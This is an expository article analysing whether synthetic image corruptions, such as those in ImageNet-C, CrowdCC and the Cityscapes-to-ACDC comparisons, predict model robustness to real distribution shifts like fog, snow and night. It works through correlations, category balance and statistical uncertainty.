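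In a benchmark with two corruptions from each of six categories, the standard deviation of the category counts is 0. One swap can leave three corruptions in one category, one in another and two in each of the other four, which raises the standard deviation to 0.58. Four swaps can produce counts of 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1.53. The example in bds-ailab's *common_corruption_benchmark*, the code for the paper, uses a value of 1.5 for the same settings, which corresponds to benchmarks that are quite lopsided but still cover all six categories.

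### What the categories depend on

The result depends on several choices that the team could reasonably have made differently, the most important of which is probably the list of 40 candidate corruptions. Benchmarks in every family can contain only corruptions from this list. The list also affects the clustering, because each candidate adds one number to every other candidate's set of scores. Adding ten more blurs would give overlap with blur more weight in the distances between corruptions, which could change the categories even for corruptions unrelated to blur.

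Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show how much can depend on a few entries in such a list. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They measured similarity without training a network on each corruption. Instead, they passed clean and corrupted images through a network trained without any of the special augmentations and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer:

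$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of numbers the network computes for image $x$ just before it outputs a label, and $t(x)$ is the corrupted image. Two corruptions are similar if they change these numbers in a similar way.

The team adjusted the severities so that the new benchmark, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, was about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50, which had 57.7% error on the new benchmark and 58.1% on ImageNet-C. Training with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, cut the error on ImageNet-C to 49.3% but on the new benchmark only to 56.6%. AutoAugment, a set of edits that a search program selected to improve clean accuracy, cut the error on the new benchmark to 55.7%. Without two of the ten new corruptions, these small gains almost disappear, with errors of 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, 57.3% for AutoAugment and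 57.4% for ordinary training.

One of those two corruptions, a kind of speckling called blue noise sample, also shows a weakness in this way of measuring similarity. It resembles the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, and every augmentation that Mintun and colleagues tested helped against it, but their measure put it far from ImageNet-C. They suggest that the measure may fail here because impulse noise has bright pixels and blue noise sample has dark ones. The overlapping score would probably have detected the resemblance, because it depends on what a network learns from a corruption, but computing it requires training one network per corruption.

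Mintun and colleagues did not test natural shifts, but they suggest that robustness carries over to a natural shift when the synthetic corruption is perceptually similar to it. They think this might explain why Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues reached conflicting conclusions. If they are right, a benchmark for a camera that has to work in fog would use corruptions that resemble fog, whereas most of the corruptions in a benchmark balanced over six categories would not resemble it. Balance makes more sense when nobody knows which shift the model will encounter.

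The small network is less of a worry. In the earlier study, Laugros and colleagues computed the overlapping scores of the ImageNet-C corruptions with both ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, a deeper network with a different pattern of connections, and got very similar results. They thought this suggested that the score doesn't depend on the architecture. That conclusion is a little too broad, since both are convolutional networks and may rely on texture in the same way. A transformer, or a network trained on far more varied pictures, might group the corruptions differently.

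There are six categories because the threshold was set at 0.5, and a stricter threshold would have required more. The interpretation of $n$ therefore depends on this division. A benchmark whose twelve corruptions cover all six categories might leave some unrepresented if there were eight. The check on the 21 models shows that six categories separate related from unrelated corruptions fairly well, but five or eight might do so too. Repeating the whole procedure with other values of $K$ would be an easy way to test this, as it needs no further training of networks.

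### Redundancy without extra training: CrowdCC

The overlapping score measures redundancy by training models. A simpler option is to test whether two corruptions affect existing models in the same way. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) does this for 17 image alterations from a benchmark that compares models with people, and finds that the models rank in much the same order under both alterations in some pairs, but not all.

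*CrowdCC*, the October 2026 benchmark for crowd-counting programs, has 23 corruptions, ranging from rain to lost data packets. The team ran 26 models on four datasets. For each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset, they recorded how much each corruption increased the counting error relative to the error on clean images, averaged over three severities. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the 104 increases for every pair of corruptions.

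Of the 253 pairs of corruptions, only one had a correlation above 0.90, and another seven were between 0.80 and 0.90. The median was 0.659 for pairs in the same family, meaning corruptions with a common source such as the weather or the lens, and 0.506 for pairs from different families. The most closely correlated pair, lens flare and haze (0.944), comes from different families, as do vignetting (darkened corners) and cast shadow (0.890). Physical cause is therefore only a rough guide to which corruptions affect models similarly.

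The median of 0.506 across families isn't comparable to the 0.10 that Laugros and colleagues found between their categories. CrowdCC's lists mix four datasets, and on one of them, ShanghaiTech B, the clean error is so small that almost any corruption causes a large relative increase. This alone raises the correlation between any two corruptions, just as clean accuracy raises correlations between benchmarks. Computing the correlations across models separately for each dataset would remove the effect.

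The CrowdCC team kept highly correlated corruptions, such as haze and flare. Haze is between the camera and the crowd, while flare occurs inside the lens, so an engineer would deal with them differently even if they harm the same models. That is a good reason to keep both in a benchmark meant for diagnosing faults. In a benchmark meant to predict natural robustness with a single average, however, keeping both gives double weight to whatever they have in common. The substitution procedure creates this kind of imbalance on purpose.

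CrowdCC also matches its synthetic rain and snow to real photographs, which neither Algorithm 1 nor the overlapping score does. It compares labelled bad-weather photographs from one of the datasets with clear ones and uses two statistics that distinguish each kind of weather from clear conditions. These are contrast and saturation for rain, and luminance and saturation for snow. At every severity, the synthetic images' values for these statistics must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs.

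This rules out rain that is far too strong or too faint, but it's a loose test of realism, because a program could lower a picture's contrast and saturation by the right amount without drawing any rain. The team adds to its caveat about rankings, saying that synthetic images may favour some models over others. Testing whether the rankings carry over would require scoring the same models on real rain and snow.

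## What the generated benchmarks showed

In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros and colleagues scored the same models on their generated benchmarks and on five natural test sets, then correlated the results. The natural sets were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Benchmarks that draw equally on many categories of corruption predicted losses on the natural sets somewhat better than narrow or unbalanced ones. But the differences are small, and they all come from the same 21 models.

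### From a benchmark family to one number

Of the 21 models, 15 have some measure meant to improve robustness, and the other six are their plain counterparts. The paper's Algorithm 2 measures how well a family of benchmarks predicts robustness on one natural test set:

1. For each model, subtract its accuracy on the natural test set from its clean accuracy. This is its residual robustness, so a larger value means a larger loss.
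2. Take one benchmark from the family and calculate each model's loss on it in the same way, using the model's average accuracy over the benchmark's corruptions.
3. Compute Pearson's $r$ between the two lists of 21 losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every benchmark in the family, and average the correlations.

For example, a model with an accuracy of 76% on the clean set, 63% on the natural set and an average of 46% over the corruptions contributes one pair of losses, 13 and 30 percentage points.

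The procedure takes little compute, even for thousands of benchmarks. Every benchmark is a selection from the same 40 corruptions, so all of them can be scored by averaging from one set of 21 × 40 = 840 accuracies. Because the families share these accuracies, they aren't separate experiments, and if one of the 21 models is unusual, it affects every result.

Step 4 gives the correlation for a typical benchmark in the family, and any single benchmark's may be higher or lower. The figures below are means over the five natural test sets.

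### Categories, balance and size

| Categories | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |

For benchmarks with six corruptions, the correlation rises from 0.668 with two categories to 0.716 with six. For benchmarks with twelve corruptions, it rises from 0.720 with four categories to 0.740 with six. The number of categories therefore seems to matter separately from the number of corruptions. Six corruptions from six categories do almost as well as twelve from four, with half the computation.

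The team measured the effect of balance by applying the substitution procedure to the family in the last row. As the imbalance grew, the mean correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. This drop is larger than the gain from using six categories instead of two. The most imbalanced benchmarks of twelve corruptions also had a lower mean correlation than balanced benchmarks with only six corruptions from three categories (0.694).

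The size of the benchmark matters least. With six categories represented equally, going from six corruptions to twelve raises the correlation from 0.716 to 0.740, and adding more raises it only to 0.748.

### ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and ImageNet-Syn2Nat

The team also ran the two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, through the same comparison. One averages 0.650 over the five natural sets and the other no more than 0.702, about the same as the lopsided families. Imbalance is a likely reason for ImageNet-C's result, because so many of its fifteen corruptions damage texture. ImageNet-P's result is harder to explain, because balance isn't its only difference from the generated benchmarks. It also consists of slight changes that build up over a sequence of frames.

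ImageNet-C may also be at a disadvantage because developers have used it to judge robustness methods since 2019. Some of the 15 robust models may score higher partly because their methods suit its particular corruptions. Mintun and colleagues found that the gains from several such methods shrink on corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. If a gain doesn't extend to other synthetic corruptions, it probably won't extend to natural shifts.

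On ImageNet-V2, however, the two older benchmarks already have correlations of 0.857 and 0.920, which leaves little room for a better design to improve on them. These high correlations also raise the two benchmarks' averages across the natural sets. Without ImageNet-V2, the averages over the remaining four sets fall to between 0.58 and 0.66.

Laugros and colleagues used their findings to build ImageNet-Syn2Nat, a benchmark meant to predict the natural robustness of image classifiers. They based its design on an average over five very different shifts, so it suits a developer who doesn't know which shifts a model will encounter, but is less clearly suited to one who expects a particular shift. If a system will mostly process new photographs much like its training images, ImageNet-V2 is the relevant natural set, and the older benchmarks already predict losses on it well.

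### Why variety helps

Statistically, a benchmark with varied corruptions should predict robustness to natural shifts better than one with similar corruptions. A model's loss on one corruption depends partly on factors that also matter under natural shifts and partly on peculiarities of that corruption. Averaging over several corruptions tends to cancel the peculiarities if they differ. Three kinds of blur share most of their peculiarities, so averaging over them cancels little.

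A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how large the effect should be. Rescale the losses on each corruption so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the models. Suppose that each of $m$ corruptions correlates at $v$ with the natural loss, and that any two of them correlate at $\rho$ with each other. The sum of the $m$ losses then has a covariance of $mv$ with the (equally rescaled) natural loss. Its variance is $m + m(m-1)\rho$, because it contains $m$ variances of 1 and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho$. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the correlation between the whole benchmark and the natural test:

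$$r = v\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

Extra corruptions add nothing if $\rho$ is 1, because the square root is then 1. If $\rho$ is 0, the correlation grows with the square root of $m$ until other limits apply, since $r$ can't exceed 1.

Laugros and colleagues give values for $\rho$. Across the 21 models, losses on two corruptions correlate at 0.67 on average if both come from the same category and at 0.10 if they don't. In a benchmark with three corruptions from each of two categories, 6 of the 15 pairs are in the same category, so the average $\rho$ is about 0.33 and the formula gives $r = 1.51v$. With one corruption from each of six categories, $\rho$ is 0.10 and $r = 2.00v$. The six-category benchmark should therefore have a correlation 1.33 times as high as the two-category one. The actual correlations are 0.716 and 0.668, a ratio of 1.07.

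The formula's predictions are also too optimistic for the other families. The table gives each family's correlation relative to that of the two-category family. The last column replaces 0.10 with 0.43, the value that reproduces the ratio of 1.07.

| Categories × corruptions from each | Observed | Formula, 0.10 between categories | Formula, 0.43 between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
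| 3 × 2 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 6 × 1 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 4 × 3 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 6 × 2 | 1.11 | 1.41 | 1.10 |

The published inputs can't all be correct. If the two-category benchmarks reach 0.668, then $v$ must be about 0.44, and the formula implies that a large enough benchmark with six categories would predict natural losses perfectly. With a value of 0.43 between categories, the fit is surprisingly good for a formula with one adjusted number. The formula then gives a limit of about 0.76 for six categories, however many corruptions a benchmark contains, which is consistent with the small gain from 0.740 to 0.748.

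The adjusted formula is less accurate about the effect of dividing corruptions unevenly among categories. It predicts that even the most uneven split of twelve corruptions among six categories, with seven from one and one from each of the others, would lower the correlation by only about 5%, but the observed drop is 8%. So 0.43 conveniently summarizes the results on categories and size, but it doesn't measure how corruptions in different categories are related.

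Corruptions from different categories behave as if their correlation were higher than 0.10, partly because 0.10 is an average and some pairs of categories are probably much more closely related than others. If half the pairs correlated at 0.5 and half at −0.3, two-category benchmarks would give $1.25v$ or $2.04v$, depending on the pair. The average of these is $1.65v$, more than the $1.51v$ that the formula gives for a pair with the average correlation. A benchmark with all six categories always contains the full mixture, so it would stay at about $2.00v$. This variation alone would reduce the predicted ratio from 1.33 to 1.22.

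The other likely reason is that a real benchmark averages raw accuracies rather than rescaled losses. A corruption on which the models differ by 40 points then affects the result far more than one on which they differ by 5, so two categories out of six can dominate the average.

Taori and colleagues published correlations for 38 corruptions, which we can use to check, with other models, how much better an average over corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts than a typical single corruption does. They used effective robustness rather than raw losses, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those above.

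| Natural test | Average of the 38 single correlations | Correlation for the average over all corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.37 | 0.50 |

According to the formula, averaging should improve the correlation by the same factor on every natural test, because the square root depends only on how the corruptions relate to one another. But averaging helps a good deal on the video frames, slightly on ImageNet-V2 and not at all on ObjectNet. The corruptions' unequal influence on the average would explain the difference. Robustness to noise predicts robustness moderately well on the video frames but hardly at all on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. If the models differ most on noise, which seems likely because so many of them were adversarially trained, noise dominates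 the average and lowers its correlation with robustness on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

A benchmark designer could test whether unequal influence is the main problem by rescaling the losses on each corruption before averaging, which requires no new images. If it is, rescaling should improve the predictions.

Variety could also help by making a benchmark a better indirect measure of clean accuracy, which would be less useful because developers already know their models' clean accuracy. When the peculiarities of individual corruptions cancel, what the losses share remains, and that may include a dependence on clean accuracy. The mean correlations above can't rule out that any improvement in correlation with natural losses comes mainly from this effect.

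### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2: above 0.85 or 0.24?

Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between ImageNet-V2 and an average over a set of corruptions that includes all those in ImageNet-C. The two teams measured different things on different models, and chance can't explain the gap between their results. With 21 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for 0.857 is 0.67 to 0.94, while the interval for 0.24 is 0.06 to 0.40.

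The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. On ImageNet-V2, models differ by only a point or two in effective robustness but vary more in residual robustness. On the line that Taori and colleagues fitted, an ordinary model with 88.3% clean accuracy would lose 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, whereas the models that Recht and colleagues tested lost 11 to 14. More accurate models also tend to lose less on corruptions, so losses on the two tests can be correlated through clean accuracy alone.

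Laugros and colleagues justify using residual robustness by stating that their models have comparable clean accuracies. The list published by Taori and colleagues includes matching models, whose accuracies range from 62.4% to 84.2%. The table shows these two extremes and some other networks from the list (in percent, with losses in percentage points).

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Loss |
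|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.4 | 32.4 | 30.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | 17.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on Instagram pictures | 84.2 | 63.2 | 21.0 |

The measure requires models with comparable accuracies, and a range of 22 points is too wide. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 loses 4.5 points less than the ordinary ResNet-50 and so counts as more robust, but its accuracy on the corrupted pictures is 9 percentage points lower. Its drop is smaller partly because it started with lower accuracy. The adversarially trained network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-R showed the same pattern. A model like this looks robust on both the synthetic and the natural test, which raises the correlation between them,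 even though its low accuracy makes it a poor choice for either.

How much of the 0.857 correlation is due to clean accuracy depends on how closely each list of losses follows clean accuracy. If both correlated with it at −0.9, the partial correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2, controlling for clean accuracy, would be 0.25, almost exactly what Taori and colleagues found. If both correlated with it at only −0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.81. The weaker relation looks more realistic for corruptions. Across the six models in the table, corruption losses correlate with clean accuracy at about −0.5, mainly because augmentation greatly reduces the loss without changing clean accuracy. Six models chosen as examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that clean accuracy isn't the whole explanation.

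The code that bds-ailab published for the paper calculates every accuracy needed for a partial correlation over the 21 real models. The repository has been read-only since April 2026, but anyone can still copy it and run this check. Doing so would help answer the question more than another family of benchmarks would.

The remaining difference is the choice of models. Taori and colleagues left standard models out of the correlation, whereas Laugros and colleagues included six plain networks alongside the altered versions, which adds models with typically large losses and widens the range. The larger study also contains big groups that may pull the correlation down. Of its 86 models altered for robustness, 27 differ from ordinary networks only by a small smoothing filter, which makes them less sensitive to shifting the picture by a pixel or so. That group is larger than the smaller study's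 entire set of 21 models. It includes three versions of ResNet-50 that score within two points of the ordinary network on corruptions and differ from it by less than a point in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Models that hardly differ from ordinary ones on either test provide little information about whether large gains carry over.

So the two correlations are compatible, and which one matters depends on the decision. ImageNet-C can help someone predict which of several quite different networks will lose the most accuracy on new photographs, although clean accuracy may provide much of the same information. The lower correlation matters to a developer who wants to know whether a method has improved a network beyond what its clean accuracy would predict. Wenzel and colleagues saw a similar drop in correlation on other datasets when they adjusted for clean error.

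### How much the gains mean with 21 models

With 21 independent models, a correlation of 0.740 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.89, and one of 0.668 has an interval of 0.33 to 0.85. The overlap doesn't show whether the difference is real, because both correlations come from the same models and natural sets. A few models that happened to make all the correlations too high would raise both figures, and the effect would largely cancel in the comparison.

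A standard test for two correlations that share a sample accounts for this. If two single benchmarks correlate with a natural test at 0.716 and 0.668, and we generously assume that they correlate at 0.9 with each other, the two correlations differ by only about 0.65 standard errors. Roughly two would be convincing. Establishing a gap as small as the one between 0.716 and 0.668 would take about 170 independent models.

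This is too pessimistic for the family averages. Each one combines many benchmarks and five natural sets, so the chance effects of any one selection tend to cancel, and the difference between two families is more stable than the difference between two benchmarks. How much more stable is hard to say, because all the averages depend on the same models. The best way to find out would be to resample the models, recompute all the family averages each time, and count how often six categories beat two. Even the resulting interval would probably be too narrow, because the 21 models include only six architectures.

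The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The correlation rises at each step from two to three to six categories, and again from four to six, and there is a good statistical reason to expect this. But the repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the families reuse the same 840 accuracies.

Even if the gain is entirely real, it is modest in practice. If losses follow a normal distribution, a benchmark with a correlation of 0.668 correctly identifies which of two randomly chosen models will lose more under the natural shift about 73% of the time. At 0.748, the highest of the family averages above, it does so about 77% of the time. The extra four percentage points are worth having because choosing corruptions well takes almost no effort, but the benchmark is still a mediocre proxy.

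Laugros and colleagues also chose the recommended settings and measured their benefit on the same models and natural sets. This usually makes a method look better than it is, because the choice partly fits chance features of the sample. The problem is fairly mild here because the team compared only a few settings and derived the six categories from networks trained on corruptions, without using the natural sets. It would be much worse if someone picked the best of several thousand individual benchmarks, since with only 21 models, some of those benchmarks would correlate very highly by chance.

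A high score for ImageNet-Syn2Nat on these data therefore doesn't guarantee that it will predict natural robustness better than ImageNet-C elsewhere. A fairer test would fix the benchmark in advance and score it on new models and at least one natural shift that wasn't used in its design. New models are easy to find, since the study by Taori and colleagues alone covers 204. The most informative test would include several architectures outside the original six and compare versions of the same network with similar clean accuracy, because clean accuracy alone can't predict which of those versions is more robust.

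## Street scenes in real and simulated fog, snow and darkness

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares street scenes in real fog, snow and darkness with the corruptions that imitate them, which the ImageNet studies couldn't do. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture as road, car, sky and so on.

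The team trained all its models on Cityscapes, 5,000 street pictures taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. For the synthetic test, the team applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions to the 500 validation pictures, using only severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The natural test was ACDC, the Swiss dataset with about 1,000 labelled pictures each of fog, night, rain and snow.

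The paper doesn't state how many models the correlations include. For Cityscapes, it lists 26 combinations of an architecture and a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image), from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023). Some ran at two image sizes.

The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class $c$,

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

$TP_c$ is the number of pixels that the model correctly labels as $c$, $FP_c$ the number it wrongly labels as $c$, and $FN_c$ the number of $c$ pixels it misses. If a picture has 100 car pixels and a model finds 90 of them but wrongly labels 30 other pixels as car, its IoU for cars is 90/130, or 69%. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, of which ACDC has 19, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Sakaridis and colleagues list a Cityscapes-trained network with an mIoU of 38.0% on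 ACDC, where its IoU is 71.9% for roads and 18.8% for walls.

### Matching each corruption with a real condition

Across the models, average mIoU over the fifteen corruptions correlates at 0.759 with mIoU on ACDC. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the correlation as slightly higher when they use each model's lowest score on any corruption instead of its average. Correlations are similar for other measures, at 0.782 to 0.858 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.688 to 0.767 for the share of all pixels labelled correctly.

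They then compared individual corruptions with individual conditions. The last two columns of the table are not in the paper and were calculated assuming 26 independent models and normally distributed scores. The final column shows how often the better of two randomly chosen models would also score higher on the synthetic test.

| Synthetic test | Real condition | Pearson's $r$ | 95% interval | Picks the better model |
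|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The true intervals are wider because the 26 combinations come from only seven architectures, six of which are versions of SegFormer that differ mainly in size.

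Synthetic snow is the best predictor in the table, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that people can easily tell the synthetic pictures from the real ones. ACDC's snow pictures also include streets where snow lies on the ground but isn't falling. A corruption can therefore predict well without looking real, so matching synthetic weather to photographs, as *CrowdCC* does, may not be necessary.

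It's less clear that synthetic snow works because it resembles snow. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, compares performance under the snow, fog and brightness corruptions with performance on ACDC as a whole. The correlation is again strong for snow and weak for fog and brightness, so synthetic snow may just be a good general test of robustness. If the resemblance matters, synthetic snow should predict performance in real snow better than in real fog or at night, but neither paper reports those comparisons.

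Fog is the clearest case of a corruption with a misleading name. Frost, which lays a partly transparent photograph of ice over the picture, predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect models in moderately similar ways, but this mostly restates the correlation. Frost could also be a better general test, like snow, in which case it would predict performance at night and in rain well too.

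Synthetic fog probably does badly on streets because the overlay ignores depth. That may do little harm in an ImageNet picture of one object at one distance, but it matters more on a long street. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that fog in benchmarks of this kind is designed more for controlled variation than for physical realism. Repeating the comparison with depth-aware fog would test whether depth is the cause, but Agnihotri and colleagues leave that to future work.

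The advantage of frost over fog could be partly chance. The standard error of the gap between 0.680 and 0.349 depends on how strongly the two synthetic tests correlate with each other, which the paper doesn't report. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be convincing if the models were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be only 1.8. The paper also reports only four of the 60 possible pairings of a corruption with a condition, and it singles out the pairing of frost with fog as interesting. Rain is missing because none of the fifteen corruptions imitates it.

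### Why brightening a picture is a poor test for night

ImageNet-C's brightness corruption raises the brightness of every pixel by the same amount, up to the maximum, so the result looks like an overexposed daytime photograph. Night makes images darker, so a model that is robust to this corruption may have no particular advantage at night.

Darkening the picture instead would solve only part of the problem. *Failure or Drift?* lists effects of evening light that a uniform change in brightness and contrast leaves out: sensor noise, automatic exposure, uneven lighting, headlights and motion blur. A street at night can have glare around each lamp and almost no detail in between. ImageNet-C includes noise and motion blur, which might predict performance at night better than brightness does, but Agnihotri and colleagues don't report either comparison.

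ACDC also differs in how it was labelled. When annotators couldn't tell what an area of a dark picture showed, they used the video and the daytime picture of the same place to label it. Darkness hides far more than brightening a daytime picture does, and models don't get the help the annotators had, so part of their night score depends on guessing hidden objects from the surroundings.

### Do better models simply do better on both tests?

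The correlations use raw mIoU, so they can be higher because generally better models score well on both tests. Segmentation models seem to follow this pattern. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2020) tested versions of one architecture, DeepLabv3+, on almost 400,000 images and found that robustness to corruptions mostly rises with performance.

Ideally, we would calculate a partial correlation that holds clean mIoU constant, but Agnihotri and colleagues show individual models' scores only as points in plots, not in tables. If clean mIoU correlated equally with both tests, a correlation of 0.87 with each would account for the entire 0.759 correlation between them. At 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.33, and at 0.5 it would be 0.68.

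The weak result for brightness suggests that the influence of clean mIoU is not that strong. Brightness is a mild corruption, and scores on it tend to stay close to clean scores. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found that clean accuracy accounts for 94% of the variation in accuracy under altered brightness. If the same were true of clean mIoU on Cityscapes, the correlation of 0.270 between brightness and night would mean that clean mIoU correlates with mIoU at night at no more than 0.50. If that limit also held for ACDC as a whole, and clean mIoU correlated at 0.8 with the average over corruptions, the partial correlation controlling for clean mIoU would be about 0.69, so most of the relation would remain. But the 94% figure comes from small images in ten classes, and I wouldn't put much weight on this estimate until someone runs the calculation on the real scores. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*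 has released its full set of evaluations, which should make that fairly easy.

A difference between generations of models could produce the correlation even if clean mIoU doesn't. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge et al., 2023) tested Cityscapes-trained models on ACDC and found recent ones far more robust than older ones with ResNet backbones. Of the 26 combinations listed by Agnihotri and colleagues, 12 use a ResNet or UNet backbone and 14 use a newer one. If the two groups were equal in size and scores on the two tests were uncorrelated within each group, the newer group would have to score about 3.5 within-group standard deviations higher on both tests to give a correlation of 0.759. That is a large gap, so the difference between generations probably isn't the whole explanation, but a smaller gap could still account for much of the correlation.

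Correlations within each generation would show whether the synthetic test also helps a developer choose between two recent models.

Neither explanation can account for the differences between corruptions, since all five correlations come from the same models. If newer models were much better under every corruption and in every condition, the fog and brightness corruptions would also have correlated strongly with their real counterparts.

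### ACDC differs from Cityscapes in more than weather

Agnihotri and colleagues say that ACDC shows regions and scenes similar to those in Cityscapes. The two datasets share the same 19 classes, but Sakaridis and colleagues filmed ACDC in Switzerland with a GoPro, on highways and in rural areas as well as in towns. They selected pictures for complex and varied scenes. A model trained on Cityscapes would probably lose some accuracy on these roads even on a clear day.

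The synthetic test has none of these differences, because it uses Cityscapes pictures throughout. The differences could have lowered the correlations, if models vary in how well they handle a new camera or country for reasons unrelated to weather, or raised them, if the same models handle any kind of change well. Either way, a correlation with results on ACDC's fog pictures does not reflect fog alone.

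A tester could use ACDC's clear partner pictures to separate the effect of fog from that of a different country or camera. With labels for a few hundred of them, the tester could measure how much accuracy each model loses from the clear picture to the real foggy one of the same street, and from the clear picture to a copy with synthetic fog. The real pictures would still differ in traffic, but they would share a country and camera model.

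### Is it still necessary to collect real pictures?

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the correlation of 0.759 that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to capture shifted images. Their results for fog and night contradict this as a general rule. A developer who used synthetic fog to choose between two models for foggy roads would do only slightly better than chance. Agnihotri and colleagues are more careful in the paper's closing section, where they call for better synthetic corruptions.

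*SemSegBench & DetecBench* counts even the weak correlations for fog and brightness as support for synthetic tests because they are positive. That is a very low standard, since a straight line accounts for about 7% of the variation when the correlation is 0.270.

The claim would also be most useful for conditions that no public dataset covers, such as dust storms or low sun. For fog, night, rain and snow, researchers can easily test a model on ACDC. Agnihotri and colleagues provide no evidence about other conditions, and the contrast between snow and fog shows how hard it is to guess which corruptions will predict real-world robustness.

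Synthetic corruptions are more convincing as a first screening. A developer could use the average over all fifteen to remove clearly weak models from a long list, then test the rest on real pictures of the conditions that matter. The developer would also need real pictures to estimate how many points of mIoU a model will lose.

### Object detection

Object detectors draw a box around each object and name it. The DetecBench half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* evaluates 61 detectors, mostly on MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. The score is again mean average precision, which here also depends on how accurately the detector places the boxes. The tests include the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions and ten depth-based ones from *3D Common Corruptions*.

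Detectors with higher clean scores also tend to score higher on their worst corruption, so here too it is hard to separate robustness from general quality. Average scores on the depth-aware corruptions correlate very strongly with average scores on the ordinary ones. The paper therefore suggests that developers who only want to compare detectors can usually skip the depth-aware versions, which take much more computation.

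That advice is reasonable for ranking detectors by their average score, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of fog are interchangeable. Detectors failed almost completely on a few depth-aware corruptions, including fog and two kinds of motion blur, but kept reasonable scores on most others, so an average over many corruptions can hide such failures.

DetecBench has no natural test, so its results can't show whether synthetic corruptions predict how detectors perform in real weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) provide a natural test. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. Scores fell most at night, by up to 62.9% of the clear-weather score. DETR, a transformer, kept the smallest share of its score over the four conditions, at 69%. Detection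 scores fell more for buses than for cars, but the bus result in fog is uncertain because ACDC's fog pictures contain only 23 buses.

Mahin and colleagues didn't test the detectors on synthetic corruptions, and five detectors would be too few for a useful correlation even if they had. Running both tests on a few dozen detectors trained on the same driving images would provide the missing evidence.

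### Camera tracking in rain, winter and evening light

*Failure or Drift?*, an August 2026 follow-up from the same group, compares how synthetic and real weather affect programs that track a camera's position from its video. Its main comparison is between two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. The error is the typical distance between the estimated and true positions after the two paths are aligned.

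Which tracker looks better depends on the type of corruption. DPVO has lower error than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 settings with ordinary corruptions such as brightness, blur and noise, but DROID-SLAM has lower error in all 33 settings with depth-aware corruptions. In DetecBench, by contrast, detectors rank almost identically under the two kinds of corruption. One likely reason is that its 61 detectors vary widely in quality, which keeps their order stable, whereas a modest change can reverse the order of two trackers.

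The team then compared three combined corruptions with real drives. The table gives DROID-SLAM's advantage over DPVO in metres, so a negative number means DPVO was better.

| Synthetic condition | Advantage | Real drive | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with altered contrast | 17.96 | Rainy afternoon | 16.40 |
| Fog with altered contrast | 2.27 | Cloudy winter morning | 5.15 |
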